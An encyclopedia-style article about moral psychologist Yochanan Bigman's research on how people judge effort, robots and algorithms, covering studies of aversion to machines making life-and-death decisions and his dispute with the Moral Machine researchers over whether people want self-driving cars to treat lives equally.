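# Yochanan Bigman and the Psychology of Moral Judgments about Machines

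## Career, collaborators and the move from human effort to machines

Yochanan Bigman is a moral psychologist at the Hebrew University Business School in Jerusalem who studies how people judge robots and algorithms. Moral psychologists describe how ordinary people come to call an act wrong or a person good, and leave it to philosophers to decide whether those judgments are right. Most experiments in the field concern human wrongdoers, but Bigman's best-known ones concern machines, such as a self-driving car heading for a crash, a program that makes parole decisions, and a hiring algorithm that disadvantages women.

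In 2018 Bigman and the psychologist Kurt Gray reported that people find a life-and-death decision less acceptable when a machine makes it than when a human does. In 2020 the two argued in *Nature* that people want self-driving cars to ignore the age, gender and status of those they might hit. Bigman and a larger group of collaborators later showed in experiments that discrimination by an algorithm angers people less than the same discrimination by a person. The central idea of these machine studies comes from Bigman's earlier research on human beings.

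### The doctorate: effort as a sign of what someone wants

Bigman took his doctorate at the Hebrew University under Maya Tamir, a psychologist who studies emotion regulation, the ways people try to change what they feel. The *Publications* page of his Hebrew University laboratory lists six peer-reviewed papers from before 2018, five of them on emotion regulation. In one, he, Tamir, Iris Mauss and James Gross reported that people who expect to succeed at regulating an emotion are more successful at it.

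The sixth paper shares its subject with his thesis, *Beyond Good and Evil: The Morality of Effort* (2018). In *The Road to Heaven Is Paved with Effort*, Bigman and Tamir (2016) proposed that observers treat effort as a clue to how much a goal matters to someone. If so, hard work should make a bad act look worse and a good act look better. The first two of their seven studies showed this effect for immoral acts, and the second through the seventh showed it for moral ones.

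The third study showed that effort mattered independently of the outcome, and the sixth showed that it mattered independently of how extreme the outcome seemed. These findings are important because people who try harder usually achieve more, so observers could have been responding to results instead of effort. In three of the studies, how important participants thought the goal was to the actor explained at least part of the effect. In two of those three, this held after the researchers controlled for perceived intention. In the last study, participants assigned monetary rewards instead of giving opinions, and effort also changed how they assigned them.

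McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024) retell one of the stories in *Most people do not "value the struggle"*. A man on a bus to work sees that a woman has dropped her wallet. In one version she is about to get off, and he picks it up and hands it to her. In the other she leaves so quickly that he has to get off and run after her. People judged the runner more moral and more deserving of a reward. The runner also gives up his ride to work, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of effort from that of sacrifice. Bigman later studied sacrifice directly in a 2025 paper with Gray and Shoham Choshen-Hillel on self-sacrifice as a cue to moral character.

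Berry and Lucas replicated the effort result in 2022. Other findings seem to conflict with it. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found in 2013 that people think worse of someone who returns a lost wallet after deliberating than of someone who returns it at once, although deliberating surely takes more effort. McManus and colleagues themselves found that between 72 and 78 percent of participants in their first studies judged a person who overcame temptation less virtuous than one who never felt any. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because in both cases observers infer what the person wants from the visible act and judge the person's wishes. Running after a stranger suggests a strong wish to give the wallet back, while hesitating suggests some wish to keep it.

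### Chapel Hill: Kurt Gray and the perception of minds

Bigman went from Jerusalem to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill as a postdoctoral researcher with Gray, on a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. The Hebrew University dates his doctorate to 2018, and *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) already lists his address as Chapel Hill. He was still there in May 2020, when the university's research magazine, Endeavors, profiled him in *Machine Morality*. He told the magazine that algorithms are often better than humans at estimating things, but added, "If it's a question of conflicting values, humans need to make that call."

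Gray supplied the theory, which he had developed with Young and Waytz in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012). They argued that people cannot judge an act morally without first attributing minds to those involved, and that moral judgment follows a template of two minds, one that intends and one that suffers. Observers see both when a man kicks a dog. On this account, kicking a stone doesn't look wrong because nobody suffers, and a falling branch hitting the dog doesn't look wrong because nobody intended it.

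In this research, perceived mind has two dimensions. Agency is the perceived ability to think, reason, plan and carry out intentions. Experience is the perceived ability to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain. People hold others responsible for their actions when they see agency in them, and they blame children less than adults because they see less agency in children. People think others deserve protection when they see experience in them, and those who see less experience in animals are more likely to eat meat.

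People attribute some agency to machines, since computers play chess and do complex calculations, but less than they attribute to an adult human. They attribute almost no experience to machines. Bigman and Gray built on this by suggesting that experience matters for making moral decisions as well as for deserving protection. They reasoned that a being that feels nothing cannot feel for others. The experiments measure what people attribute to machines, not whether machines have these abilities.

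Gray's theory that morality comes down to perceived harm is contested. Other psychologists think morality rests on several innate foundations that society then shapes. Bigman's machine studies depend only on the weaker claim that the mind people see in a decision-maker affects how they judge it, which could be true even if morality involves more than harm.

### The usual experiment

Most of Bigman's studies have the same basic design. Participants read a short story, and the researchers randomly assign each of them to a version with a human or a version with a machine. The first study in the 2018 paper is one of the simplest examples. Everyone read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. One group then read that a human driver would make those decisions in a new car model, and the other group read that an autonomous computer program would.

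Participants then rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 5: that it was appropriate for the driver (or the program) to make these decisions, that the driver or program should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the scores for the last statement and combined all three into a measure they call permissibility. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, a reliable gap between the groups must come from the difference between the stories. Each participant read only one version, so they could not adjust their answers about the driver to fit their answers about the program.

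Psychologists often express the size of such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69 percent of the lower group. Bigman and Gray planned most of their 2018 studies around an effect of that size. They calculated that they needed 105 people per group for a 95 percent chance of detecting it, and aimed for 120 to allow for participants who failed a question checking whether they had understood the story. For the driving study, they recruited people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 20 cents each.

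A gap between groups does not explain itself, and here Bigman often turns to mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into a part passing through a measured third variable and a remainder. In a machine study the third variable might be how much mind participants see in the decision-maker. The researchers estimate how far the switch from human to machine lowers perceived mind (call this *a*), and then how strongly perceived mind goes with permissibility among people who read the same version (*b*). In the standard linear case,

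total effect = (*a* × *b*) + remainder

where the product is the part that runs through perceived mind. The weak point is *b*. The researchers assign the story at random, but they do not assign the perception, so something else that shapes both perceived mind and permissibility could produce the same pattern. The caution applies equally to the 2016 effort studies and their measure of goal importance.

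### Yale: motives in people and in machines

Bigman held a second postdoctoral position at Yale, where he worked with the psychologists Melissa Ferguson and Molly Crockett. His work there produced the most general statement of the idea behind his research, a review published in August 2022 with Ryan Carlson and Bigman as equal first authors. *How inferred motives shape moral judgements* (Carlson, Bigman and colleagues, 2022) gathered the evidence that observers consider the motive behind an act as well as the act itself.

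They define a motive as an outcome or state that someone actively wants, and an intention, more narrowly, as a plan to do a particular thing. In their example, a woman truthfully tells a friend that he behaved cruelly. She clearly intends to tell him the truth, but observers will think well or badly of her depending on whether they believe she wants to help him become a better person or to hurt him.

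On this account, motives have a direction and a strength, and observers infer each from different clues. They infer direction from who benefits from an act and how the actor seems to feel about it. They infer strength from the actor's effort and sacrifice, so the 2016 result is one instance of a wider pattern. They use the actor's speed to judge whether a second motive conflicted with the first, as with the man who hesitates over the wallet.

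The review then applies the scheme to artificial agents, which people see as less driven by motives than humans are. If a machine seems to have no wish to help, that could explain why people do not want it making moral decisions. If it seems to have no wish to harm, that could explain why its discrimination provokes less outrage. The idea is economical because one perceived absence accounts for two seemingly opposite reactions. But it is also easy to apply after the fact, since almost any reaction to a machine can be attributed to a good or bad motive that it lacks. Measuring the motives people infer guards against this, and the review urges researchers to do so. It acknowledges that in much of the earlier work, researchers told participants the motive instead of letting them infer it. It also reports that inferences vary between cultures, with American but not Japanese participants suspecting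 more self-interest when helping improves the helper's reputation.

Bigman's work with Ferguson moved away from written stories. In *Judging Robot Ability*, Surdel, Bigman and colleagues (2024) ran six studies in which 2,660 people played a competitive game with a robot, then measured how competent the participants thought it was. They measured explicit impressions by asking people directly, and implicit ones through indirect tests of the associations people had formed. Occasional odd moves by the robot changed explicit impressions, but implicit impressions changed only once unexpected behaviour was moderately common. After a strong first impression, people also gave too much weight to signs of competence when revising their explicit views, a bias that didn't appear in the implicit measure. Most of Bigman's other machine studies use only explicit ratings, which may not capture everything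 a person thinks of a robot.

### Return to Jerusalem

By May 2024, when the robot study came out, Surdel and colleagues listed Bigman at the Hebrew University Business School. His laboratory's *people* page gives his rank as senior lecturer, equivalent to assistant professor. According to the school's profile *Dr. Yochanan Bigman*, he teaches business strategy and ethics, and his research includes how people cooperate with robots and algorithms at work.

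Gray has remained his closest collaborator and co-wrote ten of the thirteen peer-reviewed papers on robots, algorithms or autonomous vehicles in the laboratory's publication list, which runs to 2025. Adam Waytz, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, wrote the 2012 theory paper with Gray and Liane Young. *Holding Robots Responsible* (Bigman, Waytz and colleagues, 2019) set out what would lead people to blame a robot. Waytz later worked on the discrimination experiments.

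Mads Arnestad also worked on those experiments, and later studied how much people trust hiring algorithms once they know how the algorithms compare with human recruiters. He and Samuel Meyers, Bigman's doctoral student, were joint first authors of a 2024 paper on how manual mode, an option that lets a human take over from an autonomous machine, affects blame when the machine errs. Meyers's own research concerns people and actions that are good and bad at once.

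Bigman's work with Kai Chi Yam was mostly about robots in service and at work. One of their three papers from 2021 found that people prefer service robots that seem to have feelings, and forgive them more readily. Another found that people feel less of the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human robots cause, when the robot seems less human to them. The third found that the threat of racial and economic inequality made people more inclined to want an algorithm to decide, which complicates any simple claim that people dislike being judged by machines.

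In 2026 Bigman and several co-authors published an opinion piece in Nature Reviews Psychology titled "Human-AI interaction research needs to be embedded in psychological theory". According to the summary in the Hebrew University Business School's *Congratulations to Dr. Yohanan Bigman on the publication of an opinion piece* (2026), they warn against studies that record a current phenomenon, such as trust in ChatGPT, without explaining the psychology that produces it. Such findings can go out of date with each new version of the technology, and they do not add up to a science. Bigman and his co-authors want researchers to use existing theories or develop new ones, and to examine how far a result generalises.

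*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) also describes this problem, noting that an AI system may give different outputs to identical inputs and that an earlier study may be impossible to repeat once the developer updates the system. It holds that theories about human relationships or the use of unchanging technology are too limited for relationships with AI that change over time. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI systems affect their users in much the same way as earlier automation did, so decades of automation research remain valid but need extending.

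Bigman's own experiments fit the second view better. The 2018 driving story described "an autonomous computer program" rather than a named product, and the theory behind it also applies to machines that did not yet exist. It predicts that the more a machine seems to think and feel, the less people should object to it making moral decisions. A survey of how much people trust one chatbot does not provide a comparable prediction about the next one.

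## Why people object to machines making moral decisions

If people object to machine decisions because machines seem to lack minds, they should object to many kinds of life-and-death decision, even when the result is good. Bigman and Gray tested this with stories about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. They defined the aversion as finding a moral decision less acceptable when a machine makes it than when an adult human does, and measured it with their permissibility score, from 1 to 5.

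In the driving study, the human driver scored 4.33 and the computer program 2.80, a difference (Cohen's d = 1.60) about three times as large as the researchers had planned for. The program's score was just below the midpoint of 3, so participants were on average nearly neutral about the program and strongly in favour of the human driver. "Aversion" here therefore means a preference for people more than a strong dislike of machines.

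Participants were harsher about parole. They read about either CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions, or a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. CompNet scored 1.80 and the committee 3.42. The gap may be a little wider because everyone read that parole depends partly on the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which people probably expect a computer to handle badly.

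### Fixing the outcome

Neither story mentioned an actual decision, so participants might have expected the machine to choose badly. Bigman and Gray therefore wrote stories in which a human and a machine make the same choice with the same result. In one, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In another, Colonel Jones or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded Baghdad suburb. The missile misses him and kills four children on their way to school.

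The table gives the average permissibility ratings that Bigman and Gray reported.

| Story | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Same strike, no mention of compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

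People preferred the human every time, even when the operation succeeded and Jason regained control of his body. Another drone study compared good and bad results in one experiment. When the strike killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders, people rated both the colonel and the computer higher, and the gap between them did not change reliably.

The first surgery and drone stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", and this wording alone could have caused the aversion. Bigman and Gray left the phrase out when they repeated the drone study and when they wrote a story in which the surgery succeeded, and people still preferred the human.

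But one good result doesn't remove every doubt about a machine's competence. Someone can be glad HealthComp saved Jason and still suspect it would do worse than a doctor over a hundred such cases.

### How much perceived mind explains

Participants in the parole study also rated CompNet or the committee on twelve mental abilities. Six concerned agency, such as foresight and planning, and six concerned experience, such as fear, compassion and guilt. CompNet scored lower on agency (2.73 against 3.88) and much lower on experience (1.20 against 3.70). Mediation analysis then divided the effect on permissibility into three parts:

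−0.80 (total) = −0.39 (through agency) − 0.09 (through experience) − 0.32 (unexplained)

The researchers coded the machine as 1 and the committee as −1, two units apart, so each figure is half the difference in rating points. Doubling the figures divides the gap of about 1.6 points into 0.78 through agency, 0.18 through experience and 0.64 unexplained. Perceived mind therefore accounts statistically for about 60 percent of the aversion to CompNet.

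Each path multiplies the effect of switching from committee to computer on a perception by how strongly that perception predicted permissibility. On this coding, the switch lowered perceived agency by 0.57, and dividing −0.39 by −0.57 gives about 0.68. So, among people who read the same version and saw the same amount of experience, one extra point of perceived agency went with about 0.68 extra points of permissibility. The switch lowered perceived experience by 1.25, and dividing −0.09 by −1.25 gives about 0.07. People saw much less feeling in the computer than in the committee, but the amount of feeling they saw barely predicted what they would permit.

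The balance between agency and experience varies from story to story. In the first drone study, experience mediated more of the effect (−0.43) than agency did (−0.10). In the successful surgery, only agency mediated the effect (−0.33). The estimate for experience was −0.18, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.12, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Together, the studies suggest that both dimensions matter, but they don't show which matters more.

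These results also don't prove that perceived mind causes the aversion, because Bigman and Gray measured perceived mind rather than manipulating it. Someone who already distrusts computers may rate CompNet low on both foresight and permissibility, without either opinion causing the other. Judgments of permissibility could also affect perceived mind. In the surgery and drone studies, participants rated permissibility first, and people who had just said that HealthComp shouldn't decide may then have rated its abilities lower to match.

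Bigman and Gray ran a better test by directly changing the perceived mind of a human decider. They described a Colonel Jones to 485 people as having high or low agency and high or low experience. Permissibility was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low. This is good evidence that perceived mind affects whom people allow to decide. The result may not apply fully to machines, because people expect a computer to feel nothing, while an officer who feels little is unusual and perhaps alarming.

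### Attempts to reduce the aversion

The matching experiment with a machine had little success. Some participants heard HealthComp speak in a flat voice and say that it had no emotions, and others heard an expressive voice say that it could feel. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility was 2.43 against 2.29, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the mediation analysis, something else seemed to offset the gain in permissibility from perceived mind. Bigman and Gray suspect the uncanny valley, but they didn't measure unease. The change in voice may also have been too weak, since 1.95 out of 5 is still a low score for perceived experience.

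Appearing to have feelings does seem to help robots in other jobs, as Yam, Bigman and colleagues found with service robots in *Robots at Work* (2021). But wanting a pleasant robot to serve you is different from letting it decide whether a child has a dangerous operation.

People were more willing to let a machine advise a human than decide alone. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery, 64 chose the doctor advised by HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone. Bigman and Gray caution that both this study and the one with the voices are relatively inconclusive.

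They also varied the machine's expertise. When the doctor and the machine both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's stayed at 75, 72 percent chose the machine. This suggests that many people will set aside their aversion if they can see that the machine is more likely to succeed.

In a second version, each participant rated only one decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average. A 95 percent success rate did not reliably make participants rate it more permissible for either a doctor or a machine to decide. The expert machine scored 2.63 and the average doctor 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance. Bigman and Gray conclude that expertise helps only when a direct comparison makes it obvious. But the two versions also asked different questions. The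 first asked who should make the decision about Jason's surgery, which encourages people to think about his chances. The second asked whether it is appropriate for a machine to decide, which encourages them to think about whether it is entitled to.

Bigman's later work also uses comparisons with humans. Solberg, Bigman and colleagues reported in 2025 that knowing how hiring algorithms compare with human recruiters affects how trustworthy the algorithms seem. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) concerns the fairness of algorithms compared with humans. The researchers ran four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore about triage, or deciding which patients to treat first, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Emphasising inequality in medical outcomes increased the preference for an algorithm.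 People seem to judge a machine partly by what they think of the humans it would replace, and researchers who studied only perceptions of machine minds would miss this.

### Missing minds or cold calculation

Bigman and Gray acknowledged that they had not compared moral decisions with ordinary ones, so the aversion might not be specific to morality. They recruited only online workers in the United States and Canada, and suggested that people in Japan might be more accepting because they may be more used to robots.

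Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, did compare decisions, and they offer a rival explanation. They argue that people expect algorithms to maximise, choosing whatever scores best on some measured outcome and ignoring everything else. This is fine for finding the quickest route to work but more objectionable when someone could get hurt, because people also care about rules such as "do no harm" and about how a decision is reached.

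Their first study asked about seven decisions a health insurer makes. For all seven, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than a human employee to maximise, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. In the next study, 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to hand one of these decisions to an algorithm, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to switch companies. The average was 1.81 for choosing who received advertisements and 3.38 for deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People who saw a decision as more of a moral matter were more likely to want to leave, even compared with others judging the same decision, so the aversion does seem to grow with the moral stakes.

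Dietvorst and Bartels also found that people object when human employees trained to maximise outcomes make such decisions. The lack of a mind does not easily explain this objection, because the employees have minds, although the training might make them seem colder.

Bigman and Gray's surgery stories don't rule out this account. Dr. Jones and HealthComp make the same choice, but readers can still imagine the doctor agonising over Jason while the computer compares two percentages. The two explanations may be connected, if people expect machines to calculate because they think machines feel nothing.

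Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies on moral advice from humans and AI, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever does the most good overall, even if that means harming someone or putting strangers before family. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, participants expected AI to give more utilitarian advice than humans would, and they trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI. This supports Dietvorst and Bartels. But participants also trusted the human more when both gave the same advice, so dislike of utilitarian conclusions cannot be the whole explanation. Even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it more than with a human in future.

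Comments from participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) show the same expectation. Some called an AI's moral choices tyrannical and ruthless, and one guessed that it had instructions to save as many people as possible. Myers and Everett found in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral, but still not more moral than humans.

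### What people do with real AI systems

Participants in the 2018 studies judged imaginary machines making decisions in other people's emergencies. Bigman and Gray noted that the aversion might be weaker or stronger in people with a personal stake in the decision. Studies from 2026 suggest that what people say about machines and morality poorly predicts what they do.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real choice between two donations, one for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven, and let them make the decision or delegate it. In the first experiment, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 6.75 percent when it was another participant. In a second, larger experiment in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 percent.

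Most people still made the choice themselves. The human alternative was also a stranger with no special expertise, whereas Bigman and Gray had offered a doctor, a colonel or an expert committee. Even so, a general aversion to machines making moral decisions should have produced the opposite result. Hüholt and Szech think people use AI to shed responsibility and persuade themselves that it is capable enough to justify doing so. Consistent with this, people with an AI delegate rated AI's abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). People's stated reasons fit this explanation less well, because in the first experiment 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility.

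People show a similar split when they take advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. A language model wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposed human adviser as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their minds just as much when they thought it came from the model. In a later study, participants interacted with a working model, which persuaded them just as much whether its earlier advice had been good or irrelevant.

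In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral and other choices, some written by humans and some by language models. People did not prefer the human ones overall, and in especially difficult moral cases they favoured those written by language models. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not it had. They also tended to disagree with arguments that weighed drawbacks against benefits, as Dietvorst and Bartels would predict.

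People still tend to say they prefer human moral judgment, even though they often accept a language model's judgment in practice. But these experiments do not repeat the 2018 ones. Choosing between two donations or settling an everyday dilemma is much less serious than granting parole or firing a missile, and the original aversion may well persist in the more serious cases.

### Estimates, rules and values

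The kind of job also matters. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from enforcing rules that others have already set. In one of its studies, a bank needed someone to check that it followed ethical standards. Participants rated the bank's use of an AI at 5.24 out of 7 and its use of a human at 4.21, on a measure that included questions adapted from Bigman and Gray's permissibility scale. They also suspected the AI less than the human of ulterior motives, such as putting profit first.

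Nyilasy and colleagues compared the two roles by asking people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing a clothing company's labour rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were more open to AI as an enforcer, but both averages were on the human side of the scale.

Bigman draws a similar line between estimation and conflicts of values, which he wants humans to settle. In the 2020 interview with Endeavors, he gave spotting pandemics and adjusting prices as examples of work that algorithms could do. His experiments can't establish who ought to decide, since they only measure what people find acceptable.

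It is also hard to reconcile with his work on triage. Deciding which patients to treat first clearly involves a conflict of values, yet Bigman and colleagues present the threat of inequality as a way to make people more willing to accept AI in healthcare. One answer would be to split the decision, as most participants wanted to do in Jason's case. A machine could estimate that the operation has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and a person would decide whether to take that risk to save him from paralysis.

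## Whether people want self-driving cars to treat all lives equally

There is no time to consult anyone in the last half-second before a self-driving car with failed brakes hits someone, so the public can have a say in whom it hits only if people choose the car's rule beforehand. In their best-known dispute, Bigman and Gray disagree with the researchers who built the Moral Machine website about which rule people want and how to ask them.

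### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories to the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. In each session, visitors saw pictures of thirteen unavoidable crashes. For each crash, they clicked on the outcome they preferred, either the car staying on course and killing one group or swerving and killing another.

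The pictures varied nine things: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low status, crossing legally or illegally, passengers or pedestrians, and staying on course or swerving. For each, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely users were to spare a group with one feature than a group with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the pictures. The difference for age was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always dies, users spared the young in roughly three out of four such dilemmas.

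The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status. Users in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia favoured the young much less than users elsewhere did. Users from more unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

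Awad and colleagues pointed out that their visitors were self-selected, and warned policymakers against treating the results as definitive. They also noted that the results conflicted with the ninth rule of the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age. They predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

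### What a forced choice can record

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that every Moral Machine dilemma makes people choose between two outcomes, each of which kills a particular group. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to choose one, and the site records that choice in the same way as a choice from someone who wants cars to save women. If many people who think cars should ignore gender lean slightly towards saving women, their choices will add up to a clear preference that few of them would want a car to act on. The totals therefore can't establish that people want cars to value lives unequally.

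They also argued that if the site had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but it wouldn't follow that people want to share the road with racist cars. This is a convincing argument against basing policy directly on the totals. It is less decisive about age, because many people who think race should never count may think that a child has more to lose than an 80-year-old.

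Awad and colleagues had a partial answer. Every picture varied at least two things, so users who wanted cars to ignore age could ignore it themselves, for instance by always letting the car go straight on. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. But Awad and colleagues conceded that users could not say outright that age should not count. Bigman and Gray had claimed only that the method is "relatively insensitive" to a wish for equality. That seems right, because a person can believe in a rule without thinking to apply it to thirteen pictures in a row.

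### Three studies with another option

Bigman and Gray distinguished personal features, such as age, gender and status, from structural features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. In their first study, they asked about one feature at a time. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. After they excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, 2,352 remained.

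They gave 1,129 of these people only two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of the people given only two options, 87.7 percent chose to save women, but 97.9 percent of those offered equal treatment chose it.

The 87.7 percent may not reflect a strong preference, since Moral Machine users favoured women only weakly. The figure is probably so high because nothing else differed between the groups in Bigman and Gray's question, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer. A percentage from a forced choice shows which option people prefer, but gives little indication of how much they care.

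The second study tested whether people had liked the equal option only because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features, and asked 843 Americans. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1 percent wanting the car to spare people who were obeying the law. That is perhaps unsurprising, because crossing on red is something a person does and may have caused the emergency.

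In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only structural features, while the other also used personal ones such as age, gender and status, and 89.9 percent chose the first. But the second car combined these personal features, so anyone who wanted to spare children but disliked favouring the rich had to accept both or neither. The study therefore can't show that nine in ten people want cars to ignore age.

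Bigman and Gray saw a practical advantage in these answers. A car can treat men and women alike without a sense of fairness if it doesn't detect who is a man and who is a woman. It would also make fewer moral choices, which suits people's general reluctance to let machines make them.

Bigman said of the result in the 2020 interview with Endeavors, "People were much more, in my opinion, reasonable, moral, and nice." They may also have given the answers they thought would seem nice.

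### The reply and its sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) raised this possibility in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argued that asking about equality directly invites socially desirable answers and makes the result sensitive to phrasing. In the first study, the word "kill" appeared in both unequal options but not in the equal one. Presumably fewer people would choose the equal option if it described a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even with the milder rewording in the second study, equality answers were 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

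The drop was uneven, however. Support for ignoring gender fell by only about 5 points. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) later reported that support for ignoring age fell from 77.3 to 61.1 percent. The second study also recruited from Mechanical Turk instead of a quasi-representative panel, so the wording may not account for the whole change. The objection about phrasing is serious for the findings on age and lawfulness, but much weaker for those on gender.

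Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After thirteen decisions, users could open an optional page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, with the middle meaning that both should be treated equally. A total of 585,531 users moved at least one slider.

These users clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, the most common position was equality. Users' slider answers clearly differed from their earlier choices only on status. They had spared high-status characters in the pictures, but when they could choose equal treatment, they wanted cars to treat rich and poor alike.

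The sliders gave a very large sample an equal option, but they are a less direct test of Bigman and Gray's claim than they seem, because each one started at a rough estimate of the user's own preference instead of in the middle. The site had calculated this estimate from the user's forced choices. If a user had saved the young in the pictures, the age slider started on the side of the young, and leaving it there counted as an answer. The invitation to the page also asked users to help explain their decisions, which encourages people to describe what they have just done rather than consider what the law should be.

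Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked only the sliders that users had moved. This only partly rules out the influence of the starting positions, because someone who nudges a slider a short way still leaves it near where it began. But the starting positions can't have determined everything, or users would have left the status slider alone too. Starting every slider in the middle would have favoured equality, so a better test would have started them at random positions and measured how much that mattered. The slider results are good evidence that people want cars to ignore status, since users moved away from their own earlier choices, but weaker evidence that people want cars to favour the young.

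### Choosing a rule and choosing a victim

Both sides' data support sparing more people over fewer and ignoring gender, fitness and status. Both also found considerable support for sparing the law-abiding. The remaining dispute is mainly about age.

To explain the disagreement, Awad and colleagues suggested that the two methods might measure one stable set of preferences differently, or that people might not yet have consistent preferences about such an unfamiliar question. A simpler possibility is that the methods measure different things. In a single crash where someone has to die, even a slight preference is enough to decide who. But a rule applies to everyone, including the person choosing it, and sets out in advance whose life counts for less. Someone might hope that a car would spare a child and still not want a regulator to write age into its software.

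The question about rules seems more relevant to a regulator, who has to write them. But the public will react to particular crashes, and the evidence about those reactions is mixed. Awad and colleagues expect anger when a car kills children. According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and Cikara found in 2021 that people are outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even a group they would not have favoured, and less outraged when the victim is random.

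### From equality to impartiality

In the 2025 paper, Bigman and two German co-authors conceded that the "equal" option had been vague. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Treating them equally might mean giving each the same chance of survival, or just ignoring their gender. Paulo and colleagues prefer the second idea, which they call impartiality. They take the definition from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it.

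Impartiality in this sense rules out some reasons but does not determine what the car should do. The car also needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the options from one crash to the next. If the car stays on course, it kills the woman because she happens to be in the way, which is impartial even though she never had an equal chance of surviving.

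Some cases need two rules. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but it can swerve to kill only the mother or only the child. Choosing at random among all three outcomes might still kill both. The sensible approach is to rule out that outcome first and then choose at random between the other two.

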